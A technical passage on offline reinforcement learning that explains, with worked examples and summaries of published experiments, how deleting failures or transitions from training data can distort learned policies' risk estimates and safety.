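A neural network does not keep a table of initial values for state-action pairs missing from the data. The value it gives a missing pair depends on its design and on the remaining records, mostly those of similar states. If ordinary operation is worth 1 or 2, the network may well give overpressure a similar value. Taking the maximum over actions increases the risk of overestimation, because the highest of several rough estimates is often the most overestimated.

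Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. In one test, two DDPG learners trained on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the learner received a million steps from a trained expert, the sort of dataset that a strict quality filter might leave. It soon began to choose actions the expert never took, so the data contained no examples of those actions going wrong. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

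Their remedy, BCQ, uses a second network to propose actions similar to those recorded in similar states, then picks the proposal with the highest Q-value. On every task, BCQ matched or beat the controller that had produced the data. In a state with no records, though, the second network has to extrapolate. It would probably propose what operators did in the nearest normal states, where they don't vent.

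Extrapolation can sometimes improve a policy. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorted the unrecorded actions that a policy chose during training on HalfCheetah data into beneficial and detrimental ones. Beneficial actions were far more common on two datasets from mediocre controllers, but only about as common as detrimental ones when expert data were included. Blocking every unrecorded action would therefore prevent some improvements. But these actions were in states drawn from the dataset, where the network had records of at least some other actions to compare them with. It has no such records for a state whose data have all been filtered out.

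### Coherent batches

Data collected as whole trajectories form a coherent batch, in which every next state has a recorded action unless the run ended there. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if a coherent batch contains the starting state, and each action in a given state always has the same result, at least one policy stays within the recorded state-action pairs and has no extrapolation error. Q-learning restricted to recorded actions then finds the best such policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

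Deleting single transitions breaks this guarantee. In the plant example, the row for running fast lists B as the next state, but B no longer has any rows. The problem is more widespread with continuous measurements, because almost every state occurs only once. If a filter deletes a random 1 percent of 200,000 such rows, about 1,980 of the remaining rows lead to a state with no recorded action. Deleting the same number of rows in long stretches creates fewer gaps, but each gap omits more of the recorded sequence.

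Deleting whole runs keeps the batch coherent. If the filter had removed the complete fast run, including the step out of A, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions would learn to run slow. But coherence doesn't determine how the policy acts in states outside the data. The policy would still have no training data from B, and a disturbance could still take it there.

*State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) relaxes the restriction by allowing unrecorded actions that lead to a recorded state. If a filter deleted only the venting row, and other rows still covered both overpressure and the state that venting leads to, a policy trained with this method could in principle still learn to vent. The method would need an accurate model of which states can be reached from which others, and its theory assumes that each action has a single fixed result. A state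 with no rows becomes a terminal state whose reward is its initial value, as in Fujimoto and colleagues' construction.

### Measuring unpredictability

One way to measure how unpredictable a policy is in deleted states is to train several copies on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compare their actions in those states. The seed typically sets a network's starting weights and the order of the training data. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, disagreement in a state is the share of pairs of copies that choose different actions. If the action is continuous, disagreement is the standard deviation of the copies' outputs.

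If each copy in the plant example starts from small random values around 0, any two copies disagree in B half the time after B's rows are deleted, and the chance that five copies all vent is 1 in 32. With B's rows restored, all five vent.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, retrained several kinds of policy on identical demonstrations and ran them on a real robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Two copies of Diffusion Policy were trained on the same 100 demonstrations. One succeeded in six of ten attempts, and the other in none of twenty across two tests. Both usually missed the ball with their first grasp. The first copy recovered and reached the ball in seven of ten attempts, the second in two of twenty. Successful demonstrations probably contain few missed grasps, which would explain why the copies differed most in what they did after one.

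Four copies of SmolVLA, a larger pretrained model, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten after training on 50 demonstrations. Much of this variation came from whether the arm started moving at all. Two other kinds of policy showed no clear difference between copies. Cowling also tested the same trained policies twice and found that a policy's two scores differed by an average of two successes in ten. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking of the two Diffusion Policy copies reversed, and the copy that now did better fell from seven successes to two when retested. All the test positions lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, so the experiment shows disagreement between copies after a mistake but doesn't measure the effect of deleting data.

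*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compared five policies that behaved identically on a task with five jobs. When the task grew to between six and ten jobs, the policies behaved differently and had different chances of success, which tests on the five-job task could not have revealed. A majority vote among the five did better than picking one at random, but voting helps only if enough of the policies are right.

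*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar spread among policies that learned by trial and error in simulation. When putting a peg in a hole, some had learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which worked in simulation but not reliably on a real robot. The researchers added noise to each policy's actions and kept the policy that succeeded most often. This ranking matched real-world performance well.

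A more direct experiment would be to train one set of copies on the full data and another on the filtered data, then compare how much the copies within each set disagree in the deleted states. High disagreement would be a clear warning, but low disagreement would be less informative because copies with the same design and the same missing data can all make the same error.

### Training policies to return to known states

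One response is to train the policy to return to states that the data cover. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add slight random noise to copies of the recorded states but leave the recorded next states unchanged. They then train a model to predict which action leads from a given state to a given next state. They train the policy to imitate these predictions as well as to seek reward, so that it moves from unfamiliar states to familiar ones.

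In a test of a method called OSR, 20 steps of random actions knocked three simulated robots off course. Policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) lost between a third and a half of their usual score, while OSR policies lost little.

| Robot | Loss of score, CQL | Loss of score, OSR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 32.5% | 3.2% |
| Walker2d | 47.3% | 3.7% |
| Hopper | 51.0% | 6.2% |

These are averages over four training seeds. The improvement is large, but it depends on the robot staying close to recorded states. No robot actually made the moves from the altered states to the recorded next states. The method reuses the action recorded in the original state as the correct action for the altered one, which is reasonable only when the noise is small. The supporting theory also covers only states near recorded ones. That may be enough for a robot that has been knocked, but overpressure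 can require an action, such as venting, that no one takes in normal operation. Adding noise to normal records will not produce an example of that action.

*RAD* (2025) instead looks up good recorded states and steers towards them. In its tests, policies trained on one dataset started in states from another, which a random controller had produced. The method performed better than its competitors there, but it too needs a recorded state that it can reach.

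Another response is to collect new data where the learner is least certain. Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati (2026), in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that poor coverage can lead to "arbitrarily suboptimal or unsafe decisions". Their algorithm repeatedly picks the state whose value is most uncertain, tries an action there and updates its estimates. In a real plant, this could mean deliberately causing overpressure. If filtering caused the uncertainty, restoring the deleted rows is safer and cheaper.

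### Marking cut trajectories as timeouts

When a filter cuts rows out of a trajectory, someone has to decide how to label the last row before the cut, which in the plant example is the row for running fast. If a script marks that row as a termination, its target is 2, because no reward can follow a termination. The policy then runs fast even with initial values of −50, so the wrong label removes the only protection that pessimism offered.

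If the script marks the row as a timeout, which Towers and colleagues call truncation, the target keeps its second term and equals 2 + 0.9 × (estimated value of B). This works well if other records of B remain in the file. If another run also entered overpressure and its venting row remains, the estimate for B is −10 and the target is the correct −7. If no record of B remains, the target has the right form but depends on a guess about B's value, and in the example it is again 2 or −43.

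Timeout marks also prevent methods from combining rewards from different runs. Some methods add up the rewards of several successive rows before they use an estimate, and a timeout mark stops the sum at the cut. Suppose the next row in the file belongs to another run and has a reward of 1. Without the mark, a two-step target would begin with 2 + 0.9 × 1 and credit running fast with a reward from an unrelated run.

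Marking the cut as a timeout does not make the batch coherent again, because every next state needs its own row unless it is a real ending. Where each state occurs only once, also deleting the row before the cut would not help. The row before that one would then lack a successor, and so on back to the start of the run. If a filter cut ten rows near the end of a 200-step run, restoring coherence this way would mean deleting almost the whole run.

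## How keeping only good outcomes hides risk

Deleting whole runs keeps a batch coherent, but the guarantee for coherent batches assumes that each action in a given state always has the same result. On real machines, the same action can end well in one run and badly in another. If a filter keeps only the runs that ended well, the action looks safer than it is, even though the batch is still coherent.

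### Apparent probabilities after filtering

Suppose action a in state s leads to next state s′ with true probability p(s′|s, a), and a filter has a retention rate of k(s, a, s′) for transitions with that result. In the filtered data, the apparent probability of s′ is

p_kept(s′|s, a) = p(s′|s, a) k(s, a, s′) / Σ p(x|s, a) k(s, a, x)

The sum runs over every possible next state x. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a world with these apparent probabilities.

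For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a ramp or a detour. On the ramp, it earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it falls and gets −200, so the mean reward is −11. On the detour, it always earns 5. The table shows what happens if a filter deletes some of the falls and nothing else.

| Falls deleted | Apparent chance of a fall | Apparent mean for the ramp | Better choice in the data |
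|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | −11 | detour |
| 50% | 5.3% | −1.1 | detour |
| 80% | 2.2% | 5.4 | ramp |
| 90% | 1.1% | 7.7 | ramp |
| all | 0% | 10 | ramp |

Deleting 80 percent of the falls removes only 8 percent of the ramp transitions, so the overall retention rate is a poor indicator of the risk. The true odds of a fall on the ramp are 1 to 9, and the ramp would match the detour at odds of 1 to 41. Filtering multiplies the odds by the retention rate for falls divided by the retention rate for successes. The choice therefore switches from the detour to the ramp when this ratio drops below 9/41, or about 0.22. If the filter keeps every success, this happens once it deletes more than about 78 percent of the falls.

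Collecting more data and filtering it the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Pessimistic methods don't help either, because they penalize actions with few records. If the filtered data contains 900 successful ramp crossings and no falls, every recorded reward for the ramp is 10, so a pessimistic estimate will also be close to 10.

The bad result may also come many steps later. If a filter keeps only runs that ended in success, the chance that it keeps a transition is the behaviour policy's chance of succeeding from the next state. Suppose running a plant fast leads to high pressure 20 percent of the time, and operators finish the batch successfully in half of those cases but in 95 percent of the others. In the filtered data, running fast leads to high pressure only about 12 percent of the time, and no run with high pressure ends in failure.

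### Cloning the successes

The same filter affects a clone differently because the clone copies how often each action occurs in the remaining data. Suppose the behaviour policy took the ramp half the time and the filter deletes every fall. The clone then takes the ramp 47 percent of the time and averages −2.6, slightly better than the behaviour policy's −3. A policy trained with Q-learning on the same data always takes the ramp and averages −11.

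Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an exact clone of the successful runs never succeeds less often than the behaviour policy. But the clone copies the actions in lucky runs and, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck", so the gain can be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the behaviour policy uses them equally, cloning the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain.

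This guarantee covers how often a policy fails, but not how badly. Suppose one way of opening a valve causes an explosion 5 percent of the time, and another fails harmlessly 10 percent of the time. Cloning the successes shifts the policy towards the first.

The guarantee also depends on how the filter defines success. If it keeps only runs with a return above 8, it removes the runs that take the detour as well as those that end in a fall, so the cloned policy always takes the ramp. Russo warns that filtering by a return threshold can make a policy better at exceeding the threshold while moving it away from the true objective.

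A bad action can also look as good as a better one just because people used it more often. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dichotomy of Control* with 1,000 recorded choices between two options. In one version, the better option succeeded 90 percent of the time but made up only 10 percent of the choices, while the other succeeded 10 percent of the time and made up the rest. Each option therefore produced about 90 successes. A policy trained to imitate only the successful choices chose each option equally often and succeeded half the time, although always choosing the better one would have succeeded 90 percent of the time.

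Repeating the procedure with fresh data eventually corrects this. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that, under mild conditions, repeatedly cloning successes converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. In the ramp example, it would take 44 rounds before the policy used the ramp less than 1 percent of the time. But each round requires new runs with the latest policy, with new falls, so this is no longer offline learning. Filtering the same file again changes nothing, because only successful runs remain.

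### Policies conditioned on a high return

Some methods favor good outcomes without deleting any data. Decision Transformer (2021) learns to predict the recorded action from the run so far and the total reward the run went on to collect. The user then asks for a high total reward, and the policy takes the actions that usually preceded such a reward in the data, even though those actions often come from runs that got lucky.

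*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this risk with a gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1, while one of two gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the recorded runs that earned 1, a third used that gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages about −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

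One experiment used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, with a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. Even with the best choice of requested return, Decision Transformer averaged 0.57, compared with 0.70 for conservative Q-learning. Increasing the data from 5 percent of the dataset to all five million steps did not improve Decision Transformer's score.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much randomness such policies can tolerate. With unlimited data, the gap between the return that the user requests and the average return that the policy achieves is at most

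ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, α is the chance that a recorded run achieves the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. For a 20-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 4.8 out of a possible 20. If only one recorded run in 100 achieves the requested return, the bound rises to about 41, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum of 20.

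In one of their examples, a tiny difference in the target return changes which action the policy chooses. One action always returns 0.99, and another returns 1 with a probability of 1 percent and 0 otherwise. A policy given a target return of 1 always chooses the second action, because the first never returns exactly 1. A target of 0.99 solves this case. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues later tested a choice between a rarely used good option and a common bad one, which no target return fixes.

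Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider cloning the runs with the highest returns "quite similar" to conditioning a policy on a high return. The main difference is that cloning discards the other runs, while a return-conditioned policy can still learn from them.

A vehicle that relies on luck can crash. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated a car following another that brakes hard without warning in half of all runs. The data, which came from controllers ranging from cautious to aggressive, included some collisions.

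| Policy | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of all the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data requested | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, requested return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |

With its target return set to the highest in the recorded data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. A lower target prevented this, but finding the right value required trial and error, which a team with only recorded data can't do safely.

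The effect was less clear in more realistic simulations. On town routes with dense traffic, Decision Transformer succeeded 92 percent of the time at the highest requested return and the clone 95.3 percent, but Decision Transformer's results varied widely between training runs. On a harder set of routes, it averaged 1.7 collisions per kilometre, fewer than the clone's 4.6. Optimism about other drivers is only one source of crashes, and the clone evidently had other weaknesses.

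Policies that learn to reach goals can have the same problem. Hindsight experience replay treats a state that a run reached as if it had been the run's goal. In an example from *USHER* (2022), a robot can cross an area that has a 75 percent chance of stopping it. Only the runs that got across count as attempts to reach the other side, so the crossing looks safe. *USHER* calls this survivorship bias and corrects it by reweighting the data.

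### Remedies that still need the failures

Several methods try to separate good decisions from good luck. Paster and colleagues group runs in a way that doesn't depend on their random results, then replace each run's return with its group's average. In the gambling task, runs that took the same gamble would share a group, so a lucky win would count as −2.5. The resulting policy averaged 1.0 in that task and 0.81 in the game 2048. Villaflor and colleagues model the driver's choices and the surrounding traffic separately, then pick the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabelled recorded runs to make Decision Transformer more reliable against opponents in games with random events.

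These methods cannot recover failures that a filter has deleted. Ramp runs average −11 in the full data, but 10 once the falls are removed. The guarantee given by Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues explicitly assumes that rewards and next states occur in the data with the same probabilities as in the real system. Filtering on outcomes violates this assumption before training starts.

### Failures recorded as successes

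A failure can also stay in the data with the wrong label, for example when a broken contact sensor misses a collision. Liu and colleagues simulated this by relabelling 1, 5 or 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories in their datasets as having a high reward and a cost below the limit. They then trained several offline safe-learning methods on the altered data.

Several methods got much worse. In one group of tasks, CPQ, a form of Q-learning that penalizes unsafe actions, earned much less reward and incurred higher costs. Averaging alone would predict a smaller effect. Relabelling 10 percent of the falls in the ramp example as successes would raise the ramp's apparent mean only from −11 to −8.9, and the detour would still look better. The larger effect may arise because Q-learning selects the highest value, so a few runs that seem both safe and very rewarding can have a large influence. The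 test is less informative about deletion, since at least 90 percent of the high-cost trajectories kept their correct labels.

### When selecting on outcomes does no harm

If an action always has the same result in a given state, filtering cannot distort how likely that result appears. Fujimoto and colleagues note that one recorded transition is then enough to learn exactly what the action does, whereas a system with random results may need infinitely many. Filtering can still remove the only example of an action, which leaves a gap in the data but does not make the action look safer than it is.

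Whether a system looks random depends partly on what the log records. Suppose the robot falls whenever the ramp is wet and never when it is dry. If the log includes a moisture reading, deleting the falls removes every record of the robot taking the ramp when wet, and a policy restricted to recorded actions takes the detour in wet weather. Without that reading, wet and dry days look identical in the log, so once the falls are deleted, the ramp seems safe on both.

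Standard tests rarely reveal the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that most offline benchmarks, including the simulated robot tasks in D4RL, are deterministic or nearly so. A filter that raises scores on these benchmarks may still hide risks on a real road or in a hospital ward.

Filters are also harmless in this respect if they depend only on the state and action. The retention rate k is then the same for every next state and cancels out of the formula. For example, deleting a random half of all ramp crossings makes the estimates noisier but leaves the estimated chance of a fall at about 10 percent. Deleting every run before a certain date is also harmless if the system hasn't changed.

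Some filters, such as rules against short runs, implausible next states and incomplete records, depend on outcomes even though nobody designed them to. If eight out of ten falls disable the robot's sensor, and a script drops every row with a missing next reading, the ramp's apparent mean rises to 5.4 and the policy takes the ramp.

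## Removing failures and violations: when it makes a policy safer

There is also a strong argument for deleting failures. A learner that avoids everything missing from its data will also avoid deleted failures, so it may not need to see a crash to avoid one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Anqi Li and colleagues, develops this argument in detail. They call a pessimistic learner's tendency to stay within its data a survival instinct. This tendency would be especially useful where recording failures means causing harm, as in medicine.

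### How a learner can avoid a crash it has never seen

In the plant example, a learner that gave the deleted overpressure state a value of −50 avoided the action that led there, while one that gave it a value of 0 did not. Similarly, if a filter deletes a vehicle's crash into a wall, a pessimistic learner turns away before reaching the gap in the data, provided the data contain a better action, but a behavior-cloned policy still copies the approach to the wall.

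Li and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a small grid world with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Every recorded run that touched the lava ended early. Their learner subtracted a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action with n examples, so the penalty was five times as large for an action with four examples as for one with 100. It also gave the lowest value to runs that stopped early. They then replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with their signs flipped. The learner still reached the key every time, while a policy trained to imitate the same data failed.

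They repeated the test on simulated walking robots from D4RL and deleted the final step of every fall. Otherwise, a policy could have fallen and still stayed within the data. In one hopper dataset, the behaviour policy stayed upright for an average of 457 out of a possible 1,000 steps, and a clone of it averaged 541. A policy trained with ATAC, a pessimistic method, stayed upright for nearly all 1,000 steps when every reward was zero, and for almost as long when the rewards were reversed to penalize staying upright.

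Other methods had a weaker survival instinct. The behaviour policy for one dataset from the two-legged Walker2d lasted 840 steps. On that dataset, conservative Q-learning (CQL) without rewards lasted only 105 steps, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) lasted 831. ATAC and a related method, PSPI, both lasted almost the full 1,000. Both train the policy against a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. The critic gives the policy's own actions the lowest values that still roughly fit the recorded data, and a setting controls how close that fit must be. Li and colleagues chose that setting by running trial policies in the simulator, which a team that has only recorded data cannot do.

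### The guarantee and its conditions

Li and colleagues also proved a guarantee. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if someone had told it to maximize the recorded reward without ever leaving the data, and its policy satisfies

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the policy has left the data by step t) ≤ ι

The sum is over all steps t ≥ 0. The bound ι shrinks towards zero as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. If the data contain only safe states, a policy must leave the data to reach an unsafe one, so ι also limits the risk of a violation. The guarantee requires that at least one safe policy can stay within the data.

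The left-hand side is the probability that the policy leaves the data before a random stopping time. With γ = 0.99, that time is about 100 steps on average, so late failures add little to this probability. For a policy that always leaves the data at step 300 of a 1,000-step run, the probability is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A bound of 5 percent therefore does not rule out failure in every long run.

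To meet the requirement that the data contain only safe states, Li and colleagues suggest filtering out the unsafe ones. But their proof also assumes that the next states in the data occur with their real probabilities. Deleting rows that start in an unsafe state preserves those probabilities, but deleting rows that end in one changes them if the result of an action is partly random.

In the earlier ramp example, where one crossing in ten ends in a fall, deleting the crossings that ended in falls led even a pessimistic learner to take the ramp. Suppose the filter instead keeps those crossings, with no penalty for the fall, and deletes only the rows that start with the robot on the ground. The fallen state then has no recorded action. If the learner gives that state a value of −200, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.99 × (−200) = −10.8, and the learner takes the detour, which is worth 5.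 This second filter removes the data that starts in the unsafe state but keeps the record of how often the robot reaches it. Li and colleagues did not compare the two filters, but the second fits the assumptions of their proof.

Many datasets make it easy to remove the wrong transitions by accident. Liu and colleagues define a transition's cost as a function of the state, the action and the next state, so a rule that deletes every transition with a nonzero cost can delete the step into a violation as well as the steps that follow it.

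The requirement for a safe policy within the data is harder to meet than it looks, because the policy must stay within the data whatever happens. Suppose a surge pushes a plant into overpressure once in 1,000 runs, whatever the operator does. If a filter has deleted all overpressure records, no policy can always stay within the remaining data. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the policy has no examples of operators venting the plant to learn from. A filter can also cut every recorded path to a goal, if each path briefly crosses a forbidden zone and the filter deletes the rows inside it. Not every state needs a safe action, though, since the policy can avoid states that lack one.

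The learner must also be pessimistic enough. Formally, its policy must perform well even if each step outside the data could earn a reward as low as −(K/δ + 2), while recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1. Here δ is the tolerance for leaving the data, and K bounds the extra return a policy could earn by using it. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 102 per step, and halving the tolerance nearly doubles it. Li and colleagues proved that ATAC, PSPI and several other methods can be this pessimistic, but their list does not include CQL or IQL, which are more widely used. They also acknowledge that the theory does not account for the difficulty of finding such a policy in practice.

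### Deleting every transition with a cost

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 16 of the DSRL tasks, in which a simple robot or car has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI with three random seeds each. They set a limit of about 34 units of cost per run, which is equivalent to averaging the results over limits of 20, 40 and 80.

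With a one-line filter, the general-purpose methods ATAC and PSPI met the cost limit in nine and six tasks, respectively. The best specialized safe-learning method for each task, trained on the full data with its costs, met the limit in seven. The two general-purpose methods thus did about as well as methods designed for safety. In the four circle tasks, however, both had costs about 2.4 to 6 times the limit.

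Li and colleagues suggest that the circle datasets are difficult, since other methods struggled with them too. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because policies cloned from the safe runs met the limit in two of the four tasks.

The results are also less reassuring than the count of nine suggests. No remaining transition had any cost, so a policy that stayed within the data would have incurred almost none. ATAC's safest policy still averaged about 17 units of cost per run, and its policy for the hardest circle task averaged about 204 in runs of 500 steps. The policies therefore left the data in every task, and at least one condition of the guarantee must have failed each time. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect a more careful filter to do better.

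### Cloning only the safe runs

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler approach on all 38 DSRL tasks. They trained policies to imitate either all the recorded runs or only those whose total cost stayed within the limit. The table gives average costs as multiples of the limit, so 1 is the highest acceptable value. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns recorded for each task.

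| Group of tasks | Mean cost, all runs | Mean cost, safe runs | Mean reward, all runs | Mean reward, safe runs | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21) | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 6, rising to 17 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1, rising to 6 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0, rising to 8 |

Deleting the unsafe runs raised the number of tasks on which the policy stayed within the cost limit from 7 to 31. The effect on reward varied across tasks. A four-legged robot with a speed limit kept its full reward of 0.98 while its cost fell from 3.72 to 0.29, but the simulated cars in MetaDrive lost more than half their reward on average.

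In one driving task, with difficult roads and sparse traffic, deletion had the opposite effect, raising the cost from 1.8 to 3.25 and lowering the reward from 0.42 to 0.17. The result varied little between trained policies, so an unlucky training run probably isn't the cause. Liu and colleagues don't explain it. Costs in these tasks come from collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Perhaps the safe runs contained too few examples of correcting a drift towards the edge of the road.

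Some of the successes were narrow. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in circles, policies cloned from safe runs had a mean cost of 0.96, just under the limit. The standard deviation was 2.67, so some results must have been far above it.

Both studies used the same 16 navigation and circle tasks, so their results can be compared directly.

| Learner | Training data | Tasks within the limit | Mean cost | Mean reward |
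|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | all runs | 6 of 16 | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| Clone | whole runs within the limit | 13 of 16 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| ATAC | transitions without cost | 9 of 16 | 1.95 | 0.31 |
| PSPI | transitions without cost | 6 of 16 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Best specialized method per task | all runs, with costs | 7 of 16 | 1.21 | 0.37 |

Deleting single transitions and then training ATAC, a pessimistic learner, gave almost the same mean cost as cloning all the data. The circle tasks raise both averages, but the two are still close without them, at 1.04 for ATAC and 1.06 for the clone of all runs. The clone of safe runs has a mean cost of 0.60 on the same tasks. The strongest experimental results for deletion therefore come from clones, even though the theoretical case for it is strongest for pessimistic learners.

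The main difference is probably that the run-level filter keeps recoveries from small violations, while the transition filter removes those recoveries but keeps the approach to every violation, including the worst. Haroon and Fleming's comparison of whole runs with shorter segments, described earlier, also suggests this.

### Deleting some runs and keeping others

Liu and colleagues also tested two other filters. The first deleted the more rewarding runs from the lower half of the cost range. Most of the remaining high-reward runs were high-cost, and in the BulletSafetyGym tasks the trained policies usually earned high rewards at high cost. The second filter deleted the more rewarding runs from the upper half of the cost range. This removed the violations with the highest rewards, and the policies' costs tended to fall.

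A filter can make a policy more dangerous even if it deletes no violations. Suppose a company keeps only its fastest deliveries, and a few drivers were both fast and careful, but a faulty clock made their runs look incomplete. A cleaning script might delete those runs, which were the only examples of fast, safe driving. The policy would then learn that high rewards require violations.

When Liu and colleagues trained on smaller shares of each dataset, most methods had higher costs. Two methods based on Q-values were especially sensitive, while a safety-conscious version of Decision Transformer changed little. A strict cost limit removes more runs than a loose one, so having less data may offset some of the benefit of removing bad examples. Comparing the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size would separate the two effects.

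### Deleting the step in which a robot falls

The final step of a fall may seem worth deleting because it is a failure that no one wants a policy to imitate, and its sensor readings are often strange. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing these terminal transitions while keeping the true rewards in all other rows. The table shows the results on a Walker2d dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs.

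| Method | Score, full data | Score, falls deleted | Steps survived, full data | Steps survived, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 109.3 | −0.2 | 998 | 13 |
| IQL | 111.0 | 28.0 | 1,000 | 334 |
| ATAC | 105.9 | 108.9 | 930 | 960 |
| PSPI | 110.0 | 111.7 | 1,000 | 988 |

The recorded runs lasted 913 steps on average, and each contained at most one fall. The filter therefore removed only about 0.1 percent of the transitions, yet the CQL policy fell over almost immediately.

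CQL and IQL both scored lower on nine of ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets after falls were deleted. The exception was a set of expert Walker2d runs, which contained almost no falls. ATAC and PSPI never lost more than about seven points. ATAC improved on data from a random hopper controller, staying upright for 567 steps instead of 79. Each figure is an average over ten training seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 109 to zero.

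Li and colleagues tentatively attribute the collapse to unstable value targets. Terminal transitions are the only ones whose targets don't include the learner's own estimates. If filtering removes all of them, those estimates are no longer tied directly to a recorded outcome. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 2 points at each step can then build up to 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 points.

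ATAC and PSPI may have held up partly because both methods kept their value targets within a fixed range in this study, and not only because of their pessimism. The listed settings for CQL and IQL include no such limit. The experiment did not test the effects of the limit and of pessimism separately.

The experiment by Li and colleagues also couldn't show which part of the terminal row mattered. The next state of a terminal row in D4RL is only a placeholder, and without the termination mark the learner would have treated it as a real state, so they had to delete the whole row. In a dataset with valid final states, a team could remove the mark, the reward and the row in turn to see which removal causes the damage.

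### When no violations remain

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that training on safe data is not always enough to make a policy safe. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, they removed all unsafe data from 17 DSRL tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 units per run.

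Neither cloning nor FISOR, a method designed to avoid violations entirely, met this limit in any of the 17 tasks. Of the other safe-learning methods, CAPS and a version of Decision Transformer each met it in one task, LSPC in two and CCAC in three. Even CCAC's three successes had little value, because those policies earned zero or negative reward.

Xue and colleagues attribute the problem to states that are safe for the moment but from which a violation is inevitable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall with no room to swerve, it hasn't crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even under full braking. A filter that deletes crashes keeps this state and marks it as safe. The same happens if a human supervisor always stops a robot just before a collision,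 because the log then ends in a state that looks harmless.

FISOR normally identifies such states by estimating the worst violation that lies ahead under the best possible policy:

V(s) = min over policies of the maximum of h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …

Here s₀ is the current state s, the later states follow from the policy, and h is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative in a safe one. If every recorded state is safe, h is never positive in the data, and the estimate cannot distinguish the doomed car from a parked one. FISOR then pursues reward without any useful warning. Deleting all violations made FISOR, a method designed for safety, more dangerous than the clone, with an average cost of about 107 units compared with 44.

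These results don't directly contradict the theory of Li and colleagues, because the test did not include ATAC or PSPI. A pessimistic learner can in principle detect that the car is doomed, since every way forward leads out of the data. But the two studies share twelve tasks, and ATAC's cost was at least 17 units in each, so it would have failed the stricter limit in all of them. Its mean cost was about 36 units, compared with 42 for the clone and 118 for FISOR in the newer study. This comparison is rough because the two groups prepared their data separately, but it suggests that pessimism reduces violations without coming close to eliminating them.

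Xue and colleagues then tried to restore the missing information. They had a language model write a cautious definition of unsafe states from a description of the task, and used a simulator learned from the data to generate violations. With these additions, FISOR met the limit in 15 of the 17 tasks, although its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The method still used 100 real unsafe transitions per task to check the language model's definition. Without the checks against recorded data, safety was poor.

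They also restored 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of the unsafe data. FISOR without the additions became a reasonable alternative only when all the unsafe data were restored, and even then it earned more reward but was less safe. The version with the additions became slightly less safe as more unsafe data were restored, perhaps because the part of its training that copies recorded actions also copied violations. A learner can therefore need violations to estimate risk but still do better if it doesn't imitate them.

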